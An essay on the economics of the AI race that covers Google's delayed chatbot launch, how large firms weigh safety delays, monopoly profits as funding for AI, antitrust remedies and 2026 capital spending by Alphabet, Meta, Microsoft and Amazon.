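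Igami found that the replacement effect explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers. His 2011 draft had put the figure at 51%. Slow management doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the established firms could switch more cheaply than newcomers could enter. Simulations from the 2011 stage of the work also show that pre-emption had the opposite effect to replacement, since without it the established firms would have lagged by about 59% more. Their willingness to switch peaked in 1988, just before demand for the new drives took off, when a typical established firm had about a 37% chance of switching. That chance then fell to about 1%, because a dozen companies were already making the new drives and a latecomer could expect little profit.

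So both forces were real, and on balance the established firms still moved more slowly. But none of them had anything like Google's share of its market, and a monopolist has more to lose from a newcomer than one drive maker among many. The study is better evidence that an old business can slow a company down than that it will do so in AI. It also suggests that a company that has been waiting may move suddenly when it expects the market to grow soon.

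### When it pays to wait for safety

These models don't include safety. Suppose that launching the chatbot carries some risk of an accident that would ruin the company, and that a few more months of testing would reduce the chance of this by r. The same months would increase the chance of losing the market to a rival by p. Waiting then protects r times what the company would earn by being first. It costs p times the difference between being first and being beaten. Ignoring the revenue lost during the delay and the small chance that both things happen, waiting pays when:

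r / p > 1 − (value if beaten / value if first)

For the search company, the right-hand side is 1 − 40/90, or about 0.56. For a rival with nothing to fall back on, it is 1 − 0/30, or 1. Suppose the delay raises the chance of losing the market by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by 7. By waiting, the search company gains 7% of $90 billion, or $6.3 billion, and loses 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion, so it waits. The rival would gain 7% of $30 billion, or $2.1 billion, and lose 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion, so it launches.

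The search company can therefore have more reason than the rival both to spend money on racing and to wait. The most a company would spend to be first is how much more winning is worth to it than losing, which is $50 billion for the search company and $30 billion for the rival. Its willingness to wait depends on how that difference compares with everything an accident could destroy. A company might buy more chips than anyone else and still test its models for longer.

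This depends on the core business surviving if the company loses. If the search company would keep only $10 billion after losing, it would wait only if r were at least 0.89 times p. If it would keep nothing, it would be no more willing to wait than the rival. So when managers come to believe AI threatens all of search, they have a reason to spend more and wait less.

The result also depends on the accident destroying the core business. Suppose people kept using the search engine after a chatbot disaster, and the company still had $40 billion. Avoiding the accident would then be worth only as much as avoiding defeat, and the search company would again need r to be larger than p. If it had $60 billion left, r would have to be about 1.7 times p, and the search company would be less patient than a rival with nothing else to sell. Franchise value encourages caution only if an accident would damage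 the franchise. This weakness is more serious in a race, where a large core business makes a company more patient than its rival only if an accident would hurt that business more than losing the race would.

This calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. Suppose the accident would cost other people $900 billion on top of the company's own $90 billion. Waiting would then be worthwhile for everyone taken together if r were just over a twentieth of p, even counting the search company's lost profits in full. With p at 10 percentage points, a delay that reduced the risk by a little over half a point would be enough, while a company considering only its own interests would want a reduction of more than 5.5 points.

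Delay may also do less good than it seems to. If a careless rival launches instead and causes the same accident, the public is no safer. And if the accident would ruin every company, even the one that waited, waiting hardly reduces that company's own risk either. A manager who believes this could sincerely think the careful company should hurry to launch before a careless one does. Several companies could each believe this about the others at the same time.

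### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built a conversational system that became known as LaMDA. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't release it. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happned*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says executives feared that a release could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business, then worth more than $200 billion. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting some members of the public try a restricted version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

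OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* summarizes an account of the meeting that CNBC obtained. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". They worried that a chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Dean said that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Franchise value was a reason for caution here because, as Gizmodo reported, a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less, while a small company had little to lose.

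Neither man seems to have mentioned advertising, but others did. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes the argument that a chatbot that answered every question would give people less reason to click around the web, and so less reason to come back to Google. This is the replacement effect, but we can't tell how much each motive contributed, because they were all reasons to do the same thing until a rival appeared.

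Once people could get their answers from ChatGPT, keeping LaMDA private no longer protected Google's search advertising from chatbots. TheWrap warned at the time that Google could "cede the market" if it delayed for long enough. But ChatGPT's launch did not make LaMDA more accurate. If accuracy had been Google's only reason for waiting, it should have kept waiting until it had fixed the problem.

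Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, as the New York Times reported on 21 December. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation on Google's AI plans, under which the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing the technology. Google had also created a "Green Lane" to speed up the reviews meant to check that products were fair and ethical. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition changed Google's caution as well as its spending. A company can put more engineers on a product without accepting more risk, but Google seems to have proposed both in its presentation.

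Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after the release of ChatGPT and one day before Microsoft showed a new version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the system that Google had held back, and at first only a limited group of testers could use it. Its first promotional example included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Pichai and Dean had warned about this kind of mistake two months earlier. Investors may also have been worrying about the new Bing, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall.

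Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Google's employees found the demonstration "demoralizing". At a staff meeting on 2 March, they pressed Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, to explain how AI and search would fit together. The executives presented Bard as a companion to work with and said it wasn't a search product. So even while Google was hurrying, it kept Bard separate from search, the business Bard might damage.

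Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that members of Google's AI governance team had judged the chatbot unready because it could cause harm, and that the team's head had overruled them. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior managers, and that those managers had approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and warnings. The accounts differ on who made the decision and how seriously they took the warning, but in both, Google launched after its own reviewers had raised concerns.

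In April 2026, Pichai said Google hadn't missed the chatbot wave but had chosen to wait because systems such as LaMDA weren't reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). This matches what he told employees in December 2022, before anyone knew how the contest would turn out, though it is also more flattering than saying Google was slow.

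The reversal has a more charitable explanation. TheWrap predicted that ChatGPT would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have faced, and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. So by February, an error by Bard might have harmed Google's reputation less than the same error by LaMDA a year earlier. In the delay condition, r had fallen and p had risen, which gave a purely self-interested company two reasons to stop waiting. But a lower risk to Google's reputation doesn't necessarily mean that users were safer.

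The roles reversed in late 2025. Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and at the end of the month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. Ramzanali and Thayer write that he told employees to give lower priority to anything that didn't improve ChatGPT. OpenAI had no search monopoly or old advertising business to protect, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, and the company had very little to fall back on if they left. This is a problem for the view that big companies race because of their older businesses. Having something a rival could take is enough to give a company a reason to race, and a successful independent lab soon has that too.

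### What the executives said about their motives

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was unusually open about trying to provoke Google. "The race starts today," he said when he introduced the new Bing in February 2023. He told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In an interview with the Financial Times that month, he said Microsoft could afford to attack because any profit it made from search would be extra, whereas Google would "have to defend it all."

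As in Arrow's argument, Microsoft risked little by changing how search worked, because Bing earned little compared with the rest of the company, while Google risked its main source of profit. But Microsoft gained very little of the market. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) puts Bing's share of worldwide search at 4.5% three and a half years later. Google might have lost more if it had done nothing, so Bing's small share doesn't prove that Google's managers were wrong to be afraid.

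In July 2024, when an analyst asked about Google's spending on AI, Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. His reason was that data centres last a long time and Google could use spare capacity elsewhere in the company. This is partly an argument that overbuilding would cost Google little. A company with several large businesses can find another use for a data centre, while an independent lab that builds too many may go bankrupt. If Pichai is right, Google's other businesses give it a reason to build even when nothing threatens them.

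Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further on the Access podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought moving too slowly was the higher risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, arrived sooner than Meta had planned for, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important new technology. He was talking more about missing an opportunity than about protecting Facebook and Instagram.

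Others saw more fear in Zuckerberg's actions. Meta had spent the previous summer offering AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The technology newsletter Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) took the speed and apparent desperation of this recruiting as a sign that AI threatened Meta's core business more than the newsletter had realised. Meta competes for people's attention, and people talking to a chatbot aren't looking at advertisements on Instagram. Fear is a reasonable guess about Zuckerberg's motive, but he could also have recruited this way because he thought the potential rewards were enormous, or because Meta had just released a disappointing model.

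All three men had reasons to talk this way. Nadella was promoting a product, and the other two were justifying very large bills to their shareholders. Still, neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg gave defending an old business as the main reason for spending, perhaps because they did not want to tell investors that it was in danger.

The four companies also differ in how much they have to defend. Stratechery judged that chatbots could disrupt Google's search business, but that AI would mostly help Meta choose content and sell advertisements. Microsoft was in between, because AI would bring customers to Azure but could hurt Microsoft 365 if it replaced the office workers for whom companies buy subscriptions. Amazon had the least to fear, because AI would increase the use of AWS and might help people find things to buy. Yet Amazon has invested so heavily in data centres that its free cash flow has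 turned negative. Defending an old business may explain much of what Google did in 2023, but it can't be the main reason Amazon is spending so much.

### The argument that Google still protects Search

Pedro Dias, who has worked in search for twenty years, thinks the replacement effect still holds Google back. He had expected Google to win in AI but changed his mind in September 2026. He now thinks Google is afraid to build the product most likely to hurt Search, because Search still makes so much money. Unlike Nadella, who saw a company that had to defend everything, Dias thinks Google is defending itself by moving slowly.

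Part of his evidence is about Google's AI chips. Google designs them itself, uses some to develop Gemini and rents others to customers. One customer, Anthropic, has agreed to buy $200 billion of computing from Google over five years, according to The Information. Dias cites a Reuters report that in August, tight capacity and disputes between managers had left parts of Gemini, including its coding work, short of computing. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but hadn't released it by late September. Bloomberg had reported that the model's coding fell short of Google's internal goals. Dias admits that he doesn't know how Google's managers divided the chips, but he infers from the results that they preferred assured revenue from a customer to an uncertain gain from their own model.

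The rest of Dias's evidence is where Google has put its AI. Google added AI-written answers to the search results page and then sold advertisements around them. Dias thinks the real danger to Search is an assistant that books a trip or compares contracts for someone who never sees a results page. He points out that Google is furthest behind in this kind of product, and doubts that this is a coincidence.

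Google has been behind Anthropic in coding, but a better coding assistant would do little harm to search advertising, so protecting search probably isn't why Google has lagged there. In April its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff at Google DeepMind that they must "urgently bridge the gap", which doesn't sound like someone trying to protect the old business. Dias also cites figures from the research company Comscore that count against his argument. Gemini's share of the prompts that Americans typed into AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. His complaint about chips has dated quickly too. Google has since released Gemini 4, and Decrypt reported in October that the company attributed the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more computing power.

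If Dias is right anyway and Google does hold back some AI products to protect Search, the result could be accidental restraint, as it may have been in 2021. But in 2021 Google was keeping its chatbot private while no comparable product was on sale. In 2026 its rivals already sell assistants that write code and carry out tasks. Google rents them the computers to run these assistants, so a chip it doesn't use for Gemini can run Anthropic's Claude instead.

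## The view that monopoly money finances the race

Amazon has less to fear from AI than the other three companies do, so a simpler explanation for its heavy spending is that it could afford to start. On this view, large profits speed up AI whether or not managers are afraid, because a rich company can begin an expensive project that a poorer one would first have to persuade sceptical investors to fund. The same profits could pay for restraint, but managers would rather spend them on growth.

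### Cash that managers can spend without asking

The financial economist Michael Jensen set out the theory behind this view in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He defined free cash flow as the cash a company has left after funding every project worth its cost to shareholders. The accounting measure of the same name subtracts all capital expenditure, including wasteful spending. A company that spends its whole surplus on data centres it will never need therefore has no free cash flow in its accounts, even though it had plenty by Jensen's definition.

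Jensen argued that managers should pay this surplus to shareholders but have reasons to keep it. A bigger company gives them more power, and often more pay. Keeping the cash also lets them fund the next big project without having to justify it to lenders or investors. Jensen thought debt could help, because a manager who has promised to pay interest can't spend the same cash on expansion.

His main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose about tenfold in the 1970s, which left oil companies with far more cash than they could invest well. They kept drilling even though the industry already had too much capacity, and share prices tended to fall when a company announced more exploration. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon went into office equipment.

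High oil prices might have made drilling look sensible, so windfalls unrelated to a company's business are a cleaner test. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), by Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, examined eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits. The money hadn't improved the companies' opportunities, yet managers mostly kept it in the company and spent it, often on acquisitions that failed. The sample is small, but the managers behaved as Jensen predicted.

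The theory doesn't show that the four companies are overinvesting in AI, and Jensen wouldn't object to their data centres if they earn a good return. The claim about the race requires only that the companies started sooner, or spent more, than they would have if they had needed outsiders' agreement, so it could be true even if none of the money was wasted.

Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) gives the best evidence that profits in one business can drive spending in another. When the price of crude oil fell by about half in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses significantly compared with the typical level in those industries, even though the prospects of those businesses had not worsened. The cuts fell mostly on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before. By the same reasoning, a collapse in search advertising would reduce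 Google's spending on AI even if AI looked as promising as ever.

Head offices don't always invest money where it will do the most good. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein model a chief executive who has to keep division heads from neglecting their work to lobby for themselves. The head of a weak division gives up less by lobbying, so needs more compensation not to do it. Because the chief executive is also spending other people's money, some of that compensation comes as a bigger investment budget, which leaves weak divisions with too much investment and strong ones with too little. Scharfstein had found a similar pattern in American conglomerates, especially where managers owned few shares.

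If AI is the best opportunity these companies have, office politics of this kind would leave it underfunded. Dias's account of Google's managers quarrelling over chips while Gemini did not have enough would fit this. So internal money can slow AI as well as speed it up. Lamont's result is the better supported of the two because it comes from a sudden change in cash that the smaller businesses did not cause.

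### The long purse

A rich company can also use its money to sell below cost until a poorer rival runs out of cash, then raise its price. Lester Telser pointed out in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966) that the rich company loses money too, usually more than its rival because it sells more. Both companies would do better if the rich one bought the other. And if the rival would be profitable after the price war, lenders should be willing to fund it until then.

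Amazon has done something close to what Telser described. When it was competing with Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, in 2010, it was prepared to lose more than $200 million on diapers in one month, according to a 2020 report by the antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Quidsi's owners sold the company to Amazon in 2010 for about $545 million, and Amazon closed it in 2017.

*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990), by Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein, explains why lenders might not rescue the poorer firm. Investors can't see everything inside a young company, so they give it more money only if it performs well. This stops its managers from pocketing the profits and reporting a bad year. But it also lets a rich rival force the company to close by making sure it performs badly.

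Suppose that investors will always fund an AI lab again if it meets its revenue target, but only half the time if it misses. A search company can spend $3 billion giving away a chatbot, which raises the lab's chance of missing from 30% to 60% and so its chance of closing by 15 percentage points. If the search company would earn an extra $30 billion without the lab, its expected gain from the giveaway is $4.5 billion, so it goes ahead. The investors could make the giveaway pointless by promising to fund the lab even if it missed its target, but they would then lose their leverage over its managers.

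A lab in this position has a strong reason to hurry. Customers can get something similar for free, and launching two months earlier might be enough for the lab to meet its target. It also has less money for testing as its revenue falls.

In 2025, however, the leading labs had plenty of money of their own. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta's ruling on remedies for Google's search monopoly, records that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The valuation of Perplexity, a much smaller company that answers questions using AI, had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. One of Google's expert witnesses described capital as plentiful. A price war can't bankrupt a rival whose investors keep funding it, so this threat should grow if investors lose their enthusiasm.

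Some start-ups have run short of money anyway. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the founders of an AI company (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI) and paid to license its technology. These deals resemble Telser's friendly purchase, though the founders may have agreed more because of the cost of computing than because of anyone's low prices. *Google's hidden empire* (2025) counts more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, although "supported" can mean much less than control.

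### Giving AI away

All four companies can add AI to products people already use. In January 2025 Google stopped charging business customers an extra $20 a month for AI in Workspace, its office software. It included the features in the standard plans and raised a typical price by about $2. A start-up selling a writing assistant for $20 then had to compete with one that many customers had already paid for. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions that same month and raised the price by $3.

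Meta installed its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp without charge. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that the Italian competition authority opened proceedings over this. Google estimated that by March 2025 people were sending Meta AI more than 200 million queries a day, Gemini about 140 million and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. Bundling had brought Meta AI a large audience, but it still received far fewer queries than ChatGPT, which had no social network or search engine to promote it.

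It is hard to say whether any of these products sells below cost. Google charges nothing for the AI-written summaries in its search results. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share* (2026) gives estimates of how often they appear, ranging from 18% of US searches in one company's data to 43% of searches in another's. A Google executive told the court that US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the summaries arrived. If the extra advertising revenue covers the cost of the summaries, they pass Faulhaber's test and Google isn't subsidizing them.

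American law applies a similar test to predatory pricing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1993, a company complaining of it has had to show that its rival charged less than cost and was likely to recover the losses later. A free feature funded by advertising may never lose money, so a rich company can legally use one to wipe out the market for a stand-alone product. The maker of that product faces the same pressure whether or not its rival is breaking the law.

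Meta went further in July 2023 when it released Llama 2, which almost any business could download and use free. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay a year later that Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it no revenue, whereas it would hurt a company that depended on such sales. Giving models away also helps newcomers such as Perplexity, which takes models from Meta, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and others and trains them further instead of training one from scratch.

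Free models therefore bring more companies into the market and limit what an independent lab can charge for any model that is no better. To earn much, the lab has to stay ahead of the free models, so every month of delay costs it more. Free release also rules out one kind of restraint, because Meta can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But a company doesn't need monopoly money to release free models, since DeepSeek's funding came from a hedge fund.

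There is little evidence that labs have hurried for this reason. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, testified that the best model was only ever slightly better than the others and that another provider would soon pass it. OpenAI declared its code red after Google launched a better model, not a cheaper one. Both suggest that labs were competing on quality. Only internal documents could show how much free products added to the pressure.

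### How search paid for Google's AI

Ramzanali and Thayer argue most directly that Google's search monopoly supplied the cash, computing and data for its AI, in a brief they filed with the federal appeals court in Washington in August 2026. Google started a deep-learning team in 2011, and by the end of 2012 the team had ten people and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Google then paid $44 million for DNNresearch, a company formed by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and $650 million for DeepMind in 2014. By 2015 it was using AI to rank search results, and in 2017 eight of its staff published the transformer, the design on which today's chatbots rely.

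Google's data gives it an advantage over rival chatbot makers, because a chatbot gives better answers if it can check them against a search engine's results. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership that would let its chatbot do this, and Google declined.

Google itself has supported part of this argument. It told Mehta that penalties over search would cripple its ability to compete in AI, according to JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication at Harvard. If that is true, Google's AI business must depend a good deal on search.

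The early sums were small, though. Google bought DeepMind for about 1% of its 2014 revenue, a price any large, healthy company could have paid. Monopoly profits may have made Google's managers more relaxed about the price, but the purchase didn't require them. The brief is more persuasive about the present, when the bills are enormous and, as Ramzanali and Thayer point out, generative AI is generally unprofitable.

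Google's monopoly profits did not keep it ahead, either. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of American chatbot use in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 7%. A year later, by an estimate that Ramzanali and Thayer cite, Google took 21% of the money that developers paid for access to AI models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which had never had a monopoly, together took 67%.

Google's wealth may have done more to start the AI race than to help Google win it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December, and one of Hinton's two students left Google to join them. OpenAI later built ChatGPT on the transformer, using research Google had paid for and some researchers it had trained.

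### What AI did to the search case

Mehta's 2024 ruling described how Google used its search profits to protect future ones. Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. The payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of its other search costs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Rivals got too few searches to learn from, so their results stayed worse, and Google used its profits to pay for the next round of contracts. Mehta also found that Google had charged advertisers more than a competitive price, which is about as close as a court comes to finding economic rent.

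The government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and share its data. AI had changed the case by the time he held hearings on these proposals in 2025. No witness at the 2023 trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness in 2025 did. Mehta thought AI might weaken Google's hold on search, which no rival search engine had managed to do.

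Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025, because Google hadn't used the browser to impose its illegal restrictions. His order, which lasts six years, bans exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and Gemini, and limits default deals to a year at a time. Google also has to give qualified competitors, including some AI companies, part of its search data, and to supply them with search results and advertisements for five years.

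Mehta's reasons for allowing the payments to continue suggest that a ban might, for some years, have given Google more money for chips. He expected most people to go on using Google even if it stopped paying, so it would keep most of the searches and save the fees, which came to about $20 billion for Apple alone in 2022. He wrote that Google could then spend the savings on improving its products, and nothing would stop it from choosing AI. The government's economist expected a ban to help competition eventually but couldn't say when.

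Mehta also pointed to the money flowing to Google's rivals. Nadella had testified at the trial that search was Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" for investors. Two years later, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might replace search. That investment made it easier for Mehta to let the payments continue, and he was wary of handicapping Google in such a competitive field. The AI race thus helped Google keep the arrangements that protect its search profits, which help pay for its part in the race.

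Critics doubt that competition from chatbots will constrain Google. Kshirsagar (2025) argues in *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search* that AI start-ups face many of the old barriers, including Google's control of defaults and its advantage in data. Ramzanali and Thayer add that in January 2026, four months after the decision, Google and Apple announced that Gemini would power Apple's Siri assistant. They see this as Google using Apple again to gain the same advantage in a new market.

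MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that the order took effect on 3 February 2026, but that Google hadn't had to hand over any data by late May. A committee advising on the order still had to settle the licence terms and privacy rules. Google has since complained to the court that the government's plans go beyond what Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

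Google also wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that Apple and Mozilla chose the best product. The government wants the ban on payments, and warns that without it Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress the threat from AI before it matures. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports a similar argument from the states. The plaintiffs have not appealed over Chrome, so the main parties are disputing much less than a break-up. The appeals court had not ruled by 5 December 2026.

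Google kept its advertising business intact too. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make it sell any of the software at issue in the government's other monopoly case against it. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges had now found that Google broke the law and let it keep the tools it had used to do so. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, US agencies have no wins and three losses in trying to break up large technology companies.

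### Would a break-up slow AI?

If monopoly money speeds up AI, weaker monopolies should slow it down. But competition authorities try to create more competitors, which can speed it up instead. For example, if the data sharing that Mehta ordered works, it will help other companies build better AI products sooner.

Suppose a court separates the search company from its AI laboratory, which has been spending $30 billion a year of search profits. The laboratory now has to raise the money from investors. If they provide only $10 billion, it has to slow down. If they provide all $30 billion, it spends as much as before, but it has promised them growth and no longer has search profits to support it through a long delay. Meanwhile, the search company still has its profits and still fears chatbots, so it may start a second laboratory. The breakup would then have added a team and made the first one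 less able to delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that an extra team could make the race more dangerous.

The US broke up AT&T in 1984. Until then, the company ran most of the country's telephone system, and its revenue supported Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and Claude Shannon founded information theory. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that telecommunications patenting by US inventors rose by about 19% after the break-up, and that companies unconnected with the old monopoly were responsible for the increase. AT&T had been shutting those companies out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already have plenty of customers, so a break-up of Google would probably lead to less new activity. Even so, the precedent suggests that AI development would speed up.

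Defenders of large companies draw a different lesson from Bell Labs. They argue that only a business with secure profits can pay for research that may not produce anything to sell for ten years. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold system largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, which later won two of the lab's scientists a Nobel Prize. A lab that depended on its own sales might have dropped the project, and much safety research needs funders who are just as patient.

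This is a good argument for internal funding but a weaker one for restraint. Google's patient funding also led to the transformer. A parent company willing to wait ten years for a result will fund work on a more powerful model as readily as work on a safer one.

There are arguments for breaking up the companies besides slowing them down. *Stakeholder Capitalism's Next Frontier* (2022), from the American Economic Liberties Project, argues that the motives that lead a firm to seek a monopoly also lead it to push costs onto other people. It notes that Alphabet came first in a ranking of the most "just" companies while government agencies were suing it for abusing its power. On this view, a company's spare money makes its good intentions less important, because a few managers can put a new technology in front of billions of people without needing anyone's consent. The organization concedes that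 a giant can change a whole market by behaving slightly better, but thinks it will do so only when that is profitable.

Taking monopoly profits away from managers slows their AI development only if outside investors are more sceptical of AI than they are. Investors probably were more sceptical in 2012, when few would have spent millions of dollars on neural networks, and Google's profits may have brought AI forward by years. They weren't in 2025, when OpenAI could raise $40 billion in one funding round. A break-up then would have moved the spending to other companies without reducing it much. Monopoly money would matter most if investors turned against AI, because the independent labs would have to cut back first, while a company with search or advertising profits could carry on building.

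## Is there spare cash left?

A company can do without investors only if its own businesses bring in more cash than it spends. By the autumn of 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were still very profitable, but their spending on data centres and chips had outgrown the cash they generated. Anyone in these companies who wants money for restraint now has to compete with that spending, and with the lenders and shareholders who help pay for it.

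### The accounts for July to September 2026

The table below gives the quarter's results in billions of dollars. Alphabet's figures come from its earnings release, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta's come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), except its cash from operations, which is calculated from the other two cash figures. Microsoft's operating income comes from its release, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives the cash figures from Microsoft's call with analysts.

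| | Operating income | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 13.0 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

Microsoft's $39.4 billion is the cash it paid for property and equipment. Its headline figure for capital expenditure, $45.2 billion, also includes leased equipment. Subtracting the larger figure would still leave Microsoft with $12.8 billion in spare cash.

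Amazon's headline cash flow figures cover twelve months, so they aren't directly comparable with figures for a single quarter. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, 29% more than in the year before, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. The difference is the roughly $211 billion it spent on property and equipment, after subtracting incentives and sales of old assets. Alphabet's free cash flow over the same twelve months was positive, at $19.7 billion, because only the last two quarters were negative.

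The surplus disappeared quickly. According to their earnings releases, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had combined free cash flow of about $52 billion in the September quarter of 2024, about $61 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and about $7 billion in that of 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 quarters, their cash from operations grew by about $10 billion, while their capital expenditure doubled from about $63 billion to $126 billion. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $47.7 billion in 2024 to $14.8 billion in 2025, and then turned negative. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the September quarter of 2026 was almost as high as in the whole of 2024, and $12.2 billion more than the quarter's operating income from Google Services, the segment that contains search and YouTube.

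Alphabet's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion makes its position look a little worse than it is. Unpaid customer bills, taxes, inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash during the quarter, whereas a year earlier they released $3.8 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of the inventory is probably AI hardware, since Google now sells complete systems built around its own chips, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

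But better timing won't close the gap for long. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's capital expenditure should reach $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure averages $75 billion a quarter. Even without the $17.4 billion drain, Alphabet's operations would have brought in just under $60 billion.

An unusual charge of $9.9 billion, for an agreement with US states over social media and teenagers' mental health, lowered Meta's operating income, which would otherwise have been about $22.9 billion. The charge doesn't explain the negative free cash flow, because Meta's operations brought in more cash than the $30.0 billion that Meta (2025) reported for the same quarter of 2025. Capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion between the two quarters.

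Alphabet and Meta have already cut what they pay their shareholders. Alphabet bought back no shares in the quarter. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but nothing in the last three months, and its dividends are small, at $1.35 billion in the June quarter of 2026. Microsoft still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders, which its free cash flow easily covered. Buybacks are the easiest place to free up money, because a company can stop them without cancelling a project or dismissing anyone, but Alphabet has already used that money for data centres.

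### How the companies cover the shortfall

Alphabet has raised large sums from outside investors. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling equity, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. In the September quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion from new shares, some of which may belong to the June sale. Together, these are more than four times the quarter's shortfall, so Alphabet raised most of this money for future spending. To meet its 2026 plan, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year.

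Alphabet has also signed contracts that reach much further ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company has committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is about 1.8 times its annual revenue at the current rate. It has committed a further $130.5 billion to data centre and energy leases that haven't started. It has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, on which it pays only if somebody else fails to. Against these commitments, Alphabet expects $567.7 billion of revenue from contracts its customers have already signed.

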